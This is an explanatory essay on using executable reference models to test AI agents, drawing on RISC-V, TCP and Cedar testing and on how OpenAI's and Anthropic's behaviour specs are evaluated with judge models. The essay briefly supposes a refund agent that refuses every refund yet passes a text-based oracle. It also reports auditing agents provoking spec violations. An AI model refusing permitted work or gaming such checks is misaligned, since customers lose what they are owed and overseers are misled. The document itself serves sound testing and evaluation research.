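# Executable reference models as specifications for AI agent behaviour

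## Specifications, traces and test oracles

An executable reference model is a specification that a computer can run. Given a record of a system's behaviour, the model computes whether the rules permitted that behaviour. Processor designers and some network-protocol engineers test their products against such models. Companies that build AI agents mostly describe the intended behaviour in prose, as policies, prompts and guidelines, and use other methods to judge whether an agent has followed it. Testing agents against reference models requires a few concepts from software testing.

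A specification states which behaviour is acceptable, not how a system produces it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for companies that deploy agents, deliberately separates the two. Its behaviour contract states what must happen, within which boundaries and to what standard, and never includes configuration settings. The system under test is the processor, program or agent whose behaviour a tester compares with the specification. A trace is the ordered record of inputs, actions and results in one run of that system.

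Most specifications are prose, and nobody can run a test against prose directly. Someone has to read the document, work out the right outcome for each test and write it down by hand. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) extends this criticism to the prose prompts people now write for language models. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that prose is a poor medium for describing complex behaviour of any kind, and is almost always ambiguous and incomplete.

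A test oracle decides whether the behaviour in a test is acceptable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and define an oracle as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and responses to true or false, so it may be undefined for some sequences. An oracle can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when a program behaves incorrectly but passes, and a false alarm when it behaves correctly but fails. Barr and colleagues formalise this by comparing a real oracle $D$ with an imaginary oracle $G$ that is always right. $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$ for every sequence $a$, which rules out misses, and complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, which rules out false alarms. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

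Conformance is agreement between a system and its specification. In its simplest mathematical form, it is trace inclusion, which means that the specification allows every trace the system can produce. A tester sees only some of those traces, so finding one forbidden trace refutes conformance, but seeing only allowed traces supports it without proving it.

### An agent, its tool calls and its rules

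An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe it as a loop. Software around the model assembles a context from the conversation, retrieved documents and the list of available tools. The model generates text from that context, and the software parses the text into an action and adds the result of that action to the context for the next round. The action is often a tool call, a structured request through which the agent acts on external software. In their customer-support example, one call names the tool `lookup_order` and passes the order number A173 as its only argument.

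*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines an agent's trace as the sequence of its tool calls, each a tool name with its arguments, followed by the final written reply. That is enough to compare runs with one another. Checking a run against rules also requires a record of what the tools returned, because the rules often depend on it. For example, whether a refund came too late depends on a delivery date that the agent looked up.

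Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and gives it this policy:

> 1. Check the customer's identity before opening an order.
> 2. Pay refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and never above the price paid.
> 3. For a refund over $200, get a supervisor's approval first.
> 4. Pick one approved refund in ten at random for later review.
> 5. When refusing a customer, say why, courteously.

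A new clerk could start working from this specification on the first day. Testing whether an agent follows it is harder, partly because the agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

### Why identical inputs can lead to different actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

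$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a support agent's first move can be to look up the order, escalate, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The agent would immediately deny about 19 in 1,000 customers making the same request, compared with about one in 1,000 at a temperature of 0.5. These numbers are invented, and a real tool name usually spans several tokens, but the mechanism is real. A different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different observation, and every later round builds on that.

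At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, but its output often still varies between runs. Computers round their sums, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits, and servers change the order of addition for reasons unrelated to the request. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the arithmetic for one request depends on which others are in the batch. *CoRun* (2026) aims to remove this dependence. Another reason is caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment with eighty multi-step tool-use episodes, run one request at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. When the server recomputed everything, repeated runs matched in every token. When it reused stored computations for the part of the prompt it had already processed, one small model departed from the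 recomputed run in 37.4 per cent of episodes, and in 82.5 per cent once its weights had been compressed to four bits.

Differences this small can still affect the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent at temperature zero solved 19.8 per cent of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2 per cent in its best.

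A tester who controls the model, the server, the random seed and the environment can in principle reproduce a run exactly, but few do. *CoRun* reports that software that stops batching from changing a model's output can cut a server's throughput by up to 74 per cent. Customers of a commercial model control very little of this. For example, Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 warns that any request with a non-default temperature returns an error. Even with a fixed seed, a live order database can change between two runs.

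The variation is uneven, though. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tool names scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69, while fewer than 5 per cent of the final replies matched word for word. Newer models have since replaced these six and the figures will have changed, but the ordering makes sense, and it is a reason to check what an agent does rather than how it words its replies. Yagubyan also found that variation in the arguments did not predict failure, but I would not assume the same for refunds, where the amount is an argument.

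### Two senses of "executable"

Engineers had this problem before there were agents. In *Engineering with Logic* (2018), Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues specified TCP, the protocol beneath the web and email, and checked recorded network traffic against the specification. Running one test repeatedly on one machine could produce many significantly different traces, all of them legitimate. This led them to distinguish two meanings of "executable specification". A specification is executable as a test oracle if it can be used to compute whether a given behaviour is allowed. It is executable as a semantically complete implementation if it can itself behave like the system, perhaps slowly, and can produce every allowed behaviour.

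$A(s)$ is the set of actions that a specification allows in situation $s$. The oracle checks whether an action $a$ is in $A(s)$. The implementation produces a member of $A(s)$, and over enough runs could produce any member. If $A(s)$ always has exactly one member, the two tasks are nearly the same, because a tester can run the implementation and check that the system did the same thing. Slides for *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, about Amazon's S3 storage service, give an example. The test stores the value 5 under the key `a`, runs garbage collection, then deletes `a`. The reference model holds `{a=5}` after each of the first two steps and nothing after the third, and the real storage system has to hold the same mapping after each step.

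Suppose the refund agent now handles an $80 order. Rule 2 allows any refund up to $80, which makes 8,000 possible amounts in whole cents. An oracle can accept or reject the amount the agent paid with one comparison. A reference implementation would pick one amount, say $80, and a tester who required the agent's refund to match it would fail a valid refund of $45. To use the implementation as an oracle, the tester would have to make it run through every choice it could have made. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) identifies this need to explore all possible paths as the tricky part of using a nondeterministic specification as an oracle.

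Checking a trace is harder still when the system makes a choice that nobody can see until later. A TCP implementation may choose a number internally that affects its visible behaviour only many steps later, so Bishop and colleagues had to build a checker that carried the unknown value as a constraint and backtracked when a guess failed. They advise designers to expose such choices in the log from the start. If the log records every significant choice, the oracle can be a simple function, written in any ordinary programming language, that takes the state before, the event and the state after, and returns yes or no. For the refund agent, this would mean logging the random pick under rule 4 when it happens, so that a reviewer doesn't have to infer it a week later.

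The other option is to force the system down a single path. Engineers at the database company MongoDB considered this for a protocol in which a new leader can emerge at any time. According to *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (2020), they judged that the pauses needed to steer the software would change its behaviour enough to cast doubt on the results. They instead tried checking traces from their existing tests against the model.

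A loose specification allows many behaviours in the same situation. It can still be rigorous, though Bishop and colleagues complain that people often assume a rigorous specification must be tight. For example, "never above the price paid" is loose because it allows many amounts, but it is exact about which ones, unlike "courteously", which is vague.

A model that generates behaviour can be used to test whatever depends on the system. For example, a simulated refund agent that could produce every permitted sequence of refunds would let the shop test whether its accounting software handles all of them, including those the current agent never produces.

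### Test suites, properties and monitors

A reference model is easy to confuse with three other things that testers build. Each of them could serve the refund agent:

| Artefact | Example |
|---|---|
| Test suite | Order A173 cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago; the customer asks for $80; the expected result is a refund of $80. |
| List of properties | No order lookup comes before a successful identity check. |
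| Runtime monitor | Software in front of the payment system stops a $250 refund because the log contains no approval. |
| Reference model | For a verified customer with an $80 order that arrived 12 days ago, the model computes that any refund up to $80 is allowed and needs no approval. |

Bishop and colleagues call tests "single-point specifications". The test in the table specifies exactly what should happen with order A173, but it doesn't cover an order that arrived 31 days ago. A property applies to every run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats a property as a logical formula that a finite trace either satisfies or fails. One of its examples, that authentication must precede data access, is close to rule 1. A list of properties allows anything that none of them forbids, while a reference model is meant to specify the behaviour allowed in each situation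 within its scope. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod count plain assertions in code as specifications executable as test oracles, so there is no sharp line between a long list of properties and a model.

A monitor is distinct because it checks the agent live, and it can check against a single property or a whole reference model. With a reference model, testers also don't have to write expected results by hand, as they do for a test suite. They can vary the price, delivery date and requested amount at random, thousands of times, and use the model to check each outcome.

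### Which of the refund rules a program could decide

Rules 1 and 3 are about the sequence of events. A program can check the trace to confirm that a successful identity check comes before the first order lookup, and that an approval comes before any refund above $200. It needs each call's result as well as the call itself, since a failed identity check is still a call. It also has to confirm that the approval was for this refund and that the identity belongs to this order's owner. The policy omits both requirements because a clerk would take them for granted.

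Writing Rule 2 as a program raises questions, even though the rule is only arithmetic on two dates and two amounts and looks like the easiest of the five. One question is whether the 30 days run to the customer's request or to the payment. The rule uses the word "pay", so a customer who asks for $250 on day 29 and waits two days for the supervisor gets nothing. Another is whether the limits apply to each refund or to the total. Two $60 refunds on an $80 order are each within the price limit but together exceed it, and two $150 refunds are each below the approval threshold but together exceed it. The shop has to answer these questions, and then a program can decide every case. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think that perhaps the most important benefit of precise specification is that the author has to consider all cases and so discovers what was never settled.

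No single refund can break rule 4, because the agent may either pick it or leave it. If each refund has an independent one-in-ten chance of being picked, the probability of a hundred refunds in a row without a pick is about 0.00003. Such a trace is very strong evidence against the agent, but the rule doesn't forbid it. A program can therefore count the picks, but the verdict is statistical and applies to many runs together. The rule is also ambiguous, because "approved refund" might mean every refund the agent grants or only those that a supervisor signed off.

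Rule 5 can be split into parts, some of which a program can check. A program can check whether a message followed the refusal. If the agent must also file a reason code, a program can compare the code with the facts and catch an agent that files "too late" for an order that arrived 12 days ago. Judging whether the message gives the customer that reason, and whether it is courteous, requires a reader of ordinary language. That reader may be a person, whom Barr and colleagues treat as the last resort when no automatic oracle exists, or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether behaviour meets a written rule. Barr and colleagues also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false and probably suits a verdict on courtesy better.

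None of the policy's five rules requires the agent to pay a refund that is due. An agent that refused every refund, and politely and truthfully explained that it had decided not to pay, would break none of them, so an oracle built from the text alone would pass it.

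## Reference models in processor and protocol testing

The refund policy never requires the agent to pay anyone. A processor's specification is stricter because it fixes what the chip must do next for every instruction, given the current contents of memory and of the registers, which are small stores of numbers inside the chip. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of instructions and their effects for which any company may build chips. Software compiled for one RISC-V chip should run on another, so RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, publishes tests that compare a design's results with those expected from an executable reference model.

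### One RISC-V test from start to verdict

Engineers wrote the model in Sail, a language for describing what machine instructions do. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* describes Sail as similar to the pseudocode in chip vendors' manuals, but more precisely defined and supported by tools that can process it. A compiler turns the Sail source into an emulator, a program that behaves like a RISC-V chip and is complete enough to boot Linux.

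The instruction `ADDI` adds a constant to the number in one register and puts the sum in another. Sail expresses the sum as `X(rs1) + immext`, where `X(rs1)` is the number in the source register and `immext` is the widened constant. The constant occupies only 12 bits of the instruction, so the model widens it to the full width of a register, keeping its sign. If a test puts 10 in a register and adds −1, the model computes 9. A chip that widened the constant without keeping its sign would read −1 as 4,095 and compute 4,105.

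The model also specifies which operations a chip must reject. For example, the `SRET` instruction returns control from the operating system to the program it interrupted. If an ordinary program tries to execute `SRET`, the model raises an illegal-instruction exception, and the chip must do the same.

Two correct chips can give different results because the standard leaves many choices to the designer. For example, one chip may read a four-byte number from an address that isn't a multiple of four, while another raises an exception. The tester gives the reference model a configuration file that describes the chip. For most instructions, the model then allows only one result, which the tester can compare directly with the chip's.

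The current test framework, ACT4, automates the remaining steps, as the *riscv arch test* documentation describes. The chip's designer supplies the configuration, a memory map, and a short file that defines how a test prints a message or stops on that chip. The framework selects the tests that apply, runs the configured Sail model to compute the expected results, and compiles those results into the test programs. Each program then checks its own results as it runs on the design. People still decide which situations to test, and *Certification Test Plan*, by Baum, Carlin and colleagues, lists these as "coverpoints".

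Under the official rules in Baum and Dockser's *Architectural Compatibility Test*, the designer then files a report that contains a pass or fail for every test, the expected and actual values for each failure, the configuration, and the exact versions of the model and tools, so anyone with the same design can repeat the run. A pass is one condition for listing the design as RISC-V compatible. The tests also contribute to a certification programme, and RISC-V International's *2025-11-12 TSC Overflow Meeting* (2025) gave May 2026 as the target for the programme's first phase. Baum and Dockser call the suite a "minimal filter" and state that passing it does not show that a design complies with the architecture. Designers should have found their bugs before they run it.

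### What a comparison can miss

How much a test can detect depends on which results the tester compares. Taylor's *RISC-V Testing* describes several methods, the simplest of which is signature comparison. The test program writes its results into a region of memory, called the signature, and the tester compares it with the signature the reference model produced. This method misses any error that doesn't affect the signature. For example, a chip that adds correctly but corrupts an unrelated register would still pass. Taylor recommends planting faults in the design to see whether the signature changes. ACT4's self-checking programs have the same limit, since they check only the values they were written to check.

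Trace comparison uses a log of every instruction, so it can catch the corrupted register if the log includes it. But an interrupt, such as a signal from a keyboard or a timer, may arrive a few instructions earlier on the chip than on the reference model, and after that the two logs no longer match. Engineers also have to reconcile log formats, and a tool can skip entries it fails to match without warning. Taylor shows output from the widely used generator RISCV-DV in which one test compared fewer than half of the instructions it ran. The tool still counted the skipped instructions as covered and reported a pass.

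In lockstep comparison, the chip and the reference model run side by side, and the tester compares their whole state after each instruction. The run stops at the first mismatch, which makes the fault much easier to find. Interrupts break simple lockstep too, so a more elaborate version passes each interrupt to the reference model when the chip takes it. In Taylor's sample run, this version made 515,784 comparisons over 114,943 instructions and 214 interrupts without a mismatch. Taylor works for Synopsys, which sells the only tool known to do this, but the ranking of the methods follows from what each one checks. The reference model can't predict how many clock cycles the chip has used, so it copies the chip's own count, and even this method can't detect an error in that count.

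A tester of the refund agent has the same choice. Checking the shop's database at the end of the day, which serves as the signature, would reveal a refund of the wrong amount, but not that the agent opened the order before checking the customer's identity. Comparing every tool call would reveal both errors.

### When the reference is wrong

All these methods assume the reference model is right. RISC-V has two well-known references, which makes it possible to test that assumption. Spike, an older simulator, was the de facto reference for years. Baum and Dockser now make Sail the default and keep Spike for features that Sail doesn't yet support.

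*Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector*, by Schlägl, Ruep and Große (June 2026), compares the two simulators on vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. These instructions are hard to specify because whether one is legal depends on settings that the program changes as it runs. The researchers generated 85,338 test cases with only valid instructions and 76,955 that included invalid ones, and compared the simulators' registers and other state after each case. The simulators differed in 0.23 per cent of the cases with only valid instructions and in 3.73 per cent of the others.

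| Deviation | Tests with invalid instructions | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spike rejects the instruction, Sail executes it | 1,803 | 0 |
| Spike rejects the instruction, Sail crashes | 1,038 | 0 |
| Both execute it, with different results | 16 | 191 |
| Spike executes it, Sail crashes | 11 | 3 |

A mismatch doesn't show which simulator is wrong, and Schlägl and colleagues settled this in different ways. In the 14 cases where Sail crashed on an instruction that Spike accepted, they read the prose standard and found that Spike was right. (Their text gives 15, but the counts add up to 14.) They didn't need to consult anything for the 1,038 crashes on invalid instructions, because a model should reject such instructions without crashing. The 207 differing results came from four instructions. Two of these perform a subtraction that stops at zero, and the Sail code failed to set the flag that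 records this. The other two add up floating-point numbers, and the results were rounded differently because the simulators added the numbers in different orders. Neither result is wrong, because the standard doesn't specify the order.

The last and largest group is the 1,803 cases in which Sail executed an instruction that Spike rejected. Schlägl and colleagues suspect that Sail is wrong, mainly because Spike's vector code is older and more mature. They present this as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one. If they are right, a test built from Sail's results would fail a chip that correctly rejects the instruction and pass a chip that makes Sail's mistake. The comparison also can't detect errors that both simulators share. The percentages come from tests chosen to reach unusual situations, so they are weak evidence about ordinary programs. They do suggest that a reference model is least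 reliable about forbidden behaviour, probably because fewer people exercise that part of it.

RISC-V International has a procedure for such disputes. If a designer can demonstrate a bug in the reference model or the test, two committees vote on a waiver, which lasts only until someone corrects the test. Designers can also get a waiver if the chip's answer differs from the model's but the standard allows both. Baum and Dockser rule out waivers where the standard is ambiguous. The committee has to clarify the text instead, because a waiver for each reading would let chips behave differently. Each clarification then has to be carried into the Sail model and the tests. The minutes of RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025) record inconsistencies between the two and a request for a process to update both.

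### One specification for three operating systems

Unlike the designers of RISC-V, Bishop and colleagues had no committee or document that could settle most questions about TCP's behaviour when they set out to specify it. The protocol's official descriptions are prose memos called RFCs. The basic one dates from 1981, and operating systems adopted the dozens of later amendments at different times or not at all. The RFCs define message formats precisely but leave much of the behaviour ambiguous, and they barely cover the sockets interface, the set of calls through which programs use the network. An instruction in one early memo to accept any message whose meaning was clear, even if it broke the rules, also allowed deviations to spread. Bishop and colleagues conclude that there was no precise sense in which an implementation could be correct or incorrect.

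They took the behaviour of existing systems as the standard and tried to describe its boundary. They chose FreeBSD 4.6, Linux 2.4.20 and Windows XP. Their specification consists of rules of the form

$$h \xrightarrow{\;l\;} h'$$

which means that a machine in state $h$ may take part in event $l$ and end up in state $h'$. The event may be a call from a program, a message on the network or the passing of time. The same $h$ and $l$ can lead to many different $h'$, and this makes the specification loose. For example, when a program opens a socket, the operating system returns a number that identifies it. Unix systems typically return the next free number, while Windows may return any free number. The rule requires only that the number is not already in use, so it covers both. Where the systems differed in ways that no sensible general rule would cover, Bishop and colleagues wrote separate rules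 for each. About 260 lines of the specification depend on the operating system.

The researchers drafted the rules from the RFCs, the source code and some preliminary tests. Meanwhile, they set up a network of test machines and recorded several thousand traces of calls, messages and internal debugging records. For each trace, a checker searched for a path through the rules that would explain it. When it found none, they worked out whether the specification was too strict or the operating system had a bug, corrected the specification where necessary, and checked the traces again.

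By the end the specification accepted 2,526 of 2,603 traces for UDP, a simpler companion protocol, and 1,004 of 1,095 for TCP. The later TCP work concentrated on FreeBSD. These figures measure how well the specification fits the systems. Of the 91 TCP traces without a successful check, 42 ran into limits of the checker, mostly memory, and 6 came from faulty tests. The other 43 exposed 20 problems in the specification that Bishop and colleagues had no time to fix. They treated none of the 91 as a fault in an operating system, because they had deliberately written even strange behaviour into the specification.

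A high acceptance rate also can't show that a specification is tight enough, because a model that allowed everything would accept every trace. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that comparison with the existing systems can't determine whether it is tight enough either, since a reasonable specification has to allow more than any one of them does. But they did measure how much of the specification the traces used, and found that 142 of its 194 rules played a part in at least one successful check.

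The project found 33 issues, most of them apparent errors, although finding bugs was not its goal. FreeBSD let a program start listening for connections on a socket in any state, which could make it send malformed messages. Linux could answer a connection request with options that the other machine had not offered. The researchers found some of the issues by testing and others by reading the source code as they wrote the rules. None affected everyday traffic, but many would have been very hard to find with ordinary tests.

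The work took about 11 person-years and produced a specification of 386 typeset pages. Much of the effort went into inventing the notation and the checker, so a second such project should take less work. Between 2015 and 2018, members of the team adapted the model to a newer FreeBSD, and the checker ran about 15 times faster because of better hardware and software. They also tried 115 tests from FreeBSD's developers, the first tests of the model that the team hadn't written itself. All 115 passed after minor changes to the model. For SibylFS, a later specification of file systems, the designers kept the set of possible next states finite at each step, and their checker could process many thousands of tests in a few minutes.

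### Cedar's small model and its production code

Few companies would spend 11 person-years on a specification, but one for a smaller piece of software can be much cheaper. Cedar is Amazon's language for authorization policies, in which developers, including some who build AI agents, write rules about who may do what. Each policy either permits or forbids a kind of request. For a given request, $P$ is the set of permitting policies that apply and $F$ the set of forbidding ones. Cedar's decision is

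$$\text{allow} \iff P \neq \varnothing \;\text{ and }\; F = \varnothing.$$

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe two versions of the software that makes this decision. The production code, written in Rust, has 15,693 lines, including optimisations, helpful error messages and a parser that the reference model leaves out. The reference model has 1,673 lines and is written only to be readable and correct. It is in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The team used Lean to prove, for example, that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one. Such proofs test the reference model itself more thoroughly than the Sail comparison or the TCP traces could. While attempting them, the team found four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them.

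A program compares the production code with the model by generating random policies, data and requests and giving both versions the same input. Most purely random input refers to things that don't exist, so it tests only the error handling. The generator therefore creates a schema, a description of the kinds of users and resources, before building policies and requests that fit it. Even so, 35.5 per cent of the conditions in the generated policies were just the word "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent.

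Random testing found 21 bugs, ten through mismatches with the model and eleven through checks that need no model, such as whether a policy is unchanged after being printed and read back in. As with RISC-V, a mismatch could come from an error in the model. In one case, the Lean version wrongly rejected a valid form of internet address. In another, the two versions gave different lengths for a string, because length can be counted in bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team decided that the string-length feature would confuse users and removed it from the language.

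Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. In three cases the generator never produced an input that triggered the bug. One of these bugs, which the team found through a proof, could make a validator run forever. Three others needed malformed input, which the generator wasn't built to produce, and the last three were in functions that no test called. They don't blame the model for any of the nine. The weakness was in the choice of inputs, even though the tests ran millions of them every day.

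Amazon still works this way. According to Lean's website, no version of Cedar is released unless its model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends the method to tools that analyse policies, for example to check whether a policy denies every request. Modelling five such analyses and proving them correct took one working day, using an existing framework. Supporting each of three substantial additions to the language took four to eight days.

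### Which of these conditions an AI agent meets

These projects succeeded under favourable conditions, beginning with a fixed interface. An instruction, a sockets call and a Cedar request each have a defined form, so a program can generate them and a model can interpret them. An agent's tool calls have a defined form too, so the refund agent's actions meet this condition as long as the shop doesn't keep changing its tools. Its inputs don't, because customers write whatever they like. A generator of random sentences would have the same trouble as a generator of random policies, so the tester needs customers who are confused, persistent or dishonest in believable ways.

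Outputs also have to be observable. An agent's tool calls are fairly easy to observe, because software outside the language model carries out each one and can log it with its result. Messages to customers are just as easy to record, but a reference model that works on events can't use them until something classifies each message as an event, such as a refund refusal or a request for a receipt.

Someone must also have the authority to decide what is correct. The shop is better placed than Bishop and colleagues were, because it wrote the policy and can decide whether the 30-day limit applies to the request or the payment. It could also drop a rule that causes trouble, as the Cedar team dropped string length. This works only when a rule has a single owner who is willing to answer such questions, and it helps little with courtesy, because two supervisors at the same shop might disagree about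 it.

Agents fall furthest short on repetition, because their tests are slow and expensive to repeat. Cedar's production code takes about 10 microseconds to decide a typical request, so a million decisions take about ten seconds. If a conversation with the refund agent takes 30 seconds, a million run one after another would take almost a year. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. Each conversation is also weaker evidence than a chip test, because an agent that handles a request properly once may not do so again, whereas a chip that adds two numbers correctly normally will. This variation doesn't prevent the use of a reference model, since TCP traces also varied from run to run and Bishop and colleagues could still judge each one separately. But the tester needs to run the same request many times, and nearly all of the cost comes from running the agent, since a computer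 can check a short refund trace almost instantly.

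## How prose behaviour policies are checked now

The refund shop has five rules, but the companies that make the language models inside such agents have hundreds, because their rules have to cover almost anything a person might ask. They write these rules in prose and check whether a model follows them mostly by having another language model grade its replies.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

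The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as an interface that covers the intended behaviour but not how training produces it. Every section has one of five authority levels: root, system, developer, user or guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, a principle OpenAI calls the chain of command. No user or developer can override the hard rules at the root and system levels, so a model should refuse to help someone make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. A user needs an explicit instruction to switch off a user-level default such as objectivity, but a hint in the conversation can be enough to override a guideline on tone.

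The Spec offers considerations instead of rules for grey areas. For example, an agent whose actions have side effects should favour reversible steps but balance this against finishing the task quickly. The Spec also contains short examples of good and bad replies. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

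On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance and acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. One change that matters for agents is that the rule on controlling side effects moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

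Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is about 30,000 words long, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes guiding a model through clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating its good judgment. Mowshowitz reads the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to the Model Spec's rules of action. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

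### Turning a clause into a score

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures adherence to its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe take a clause, such as the one requiring the model to follow all applicable instructions unless they conflict with a higher authority, and write a short conversation that tests it. In one conversation, a developer has set up "HaikuBot", which may only reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. Under the rubric for this prompt, only a single haiku complies.

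After the model under test replies, a judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the whole Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and returns a score from 1 to 7. The software takes the median of five such scores and counts a 6 or 7 as compliant. The full set has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. To check the rubrics, the team wrote hypothetical replies, had people label them, and looked for cases where the judge's verdict differed from the label. A mismatch could come from the rubric, the judge or the person, so someone had to investigate each one, as with a mismatch between a chip and its reference model.

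In March 2026, compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87 per cent. OpenAI has since superseded all six models and changed the Spec, so these figures are out of date. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously even for that time, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

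Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec alone should in theory be enough for the judge, but that in practice the rubrics made its verdicts more accurate. A rubric is a person's answer for one prompt, much like the expected result in an ordinary test suite, so it doesn't help the judge with other prompts. The published prompts cover only text. OpenAI tests agentic behaviour internally with other evaluations, so the public scores leave out tool calls, which are the easiest part of an agent's behaviour for a program to judge.

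*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also automated the writing of prompts. For each statement in a company's document, one model proposed scenarios, turned them into prompts, and used a judge's scores to search for prompts that tested the statement well. This produced 2,360 prompts for 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper's minimum standard is that a company's model should satisfy the company's own document when that model is also the judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These results are also dated, since they come from models of 2024 and 2025 and from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They don't estimate everyday behaviour, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad replies.

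Later work made the tests harder. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) split Claude's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, and had an auditing agent try to provoke violations. The violation rate fell from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Newer models have replaced these as well. Anthropic's own method, described in *Constitutional Adherence*, focuses on 40 areas where the constitution differs from what any well-behaved model would do. A judge scores each conversation from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. A zero can mean that the model did a competent but unremarkable job or that the dimension never came up.

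GPT-4o failed 28 per cent of OpenAI's prompts, but Jakkli and colleagues measured a violation rate of 11.7 per cent. Both figures can be right because the two tests used different prompts and thresholds. Chan warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that an adherence figure such as 95 per cent, or a difference between 95 and 98 per cent, may not mean much.

### How far judges agree

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested both AI models and the judge models that grade them in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They generated requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Three judge models, each given the complete Model Spec, graded 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.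 Claude Sonnet 4 graded 48.1 per cent of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. The three pairs of judges agreed on 67.5, 72.4 and 76.8 per cent of replies, an average of 72.25 per cent.

This sounds better than it is, because judges who flagged replies at random would still agree on many of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for such coincidences:

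$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is the average agreement between pairs of judges and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On average the judges flagged about 40 per cent of the replies. Two judges flagging at random at that rate would both flag a reply with probability $0.4^2$ and both pass it with probability $0.6^2$, so $P_e = 0.52$. Kappa is therefore $(0.7225 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.42$. The judges achieved 42 per cent of the possible improvement over chance, and researchers usually call a kappa of this size moderate agreement.

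With agreement this low, how a tester combines the verdicts can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues took the requests on which five OpenAI models differed most and measured how often all five replies broke the Spec. The rate was 9.7 per cent if a majority of judges had to flag each reply, and 49.4 per cent if one judge was enough.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text, and their examples support this. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The judge o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged it because leaving out two established theories made it less accurate. The Spec required factual accuracy but didn't specify whether omissions count as inaccuracies, and two careful people could disagree in the same way.

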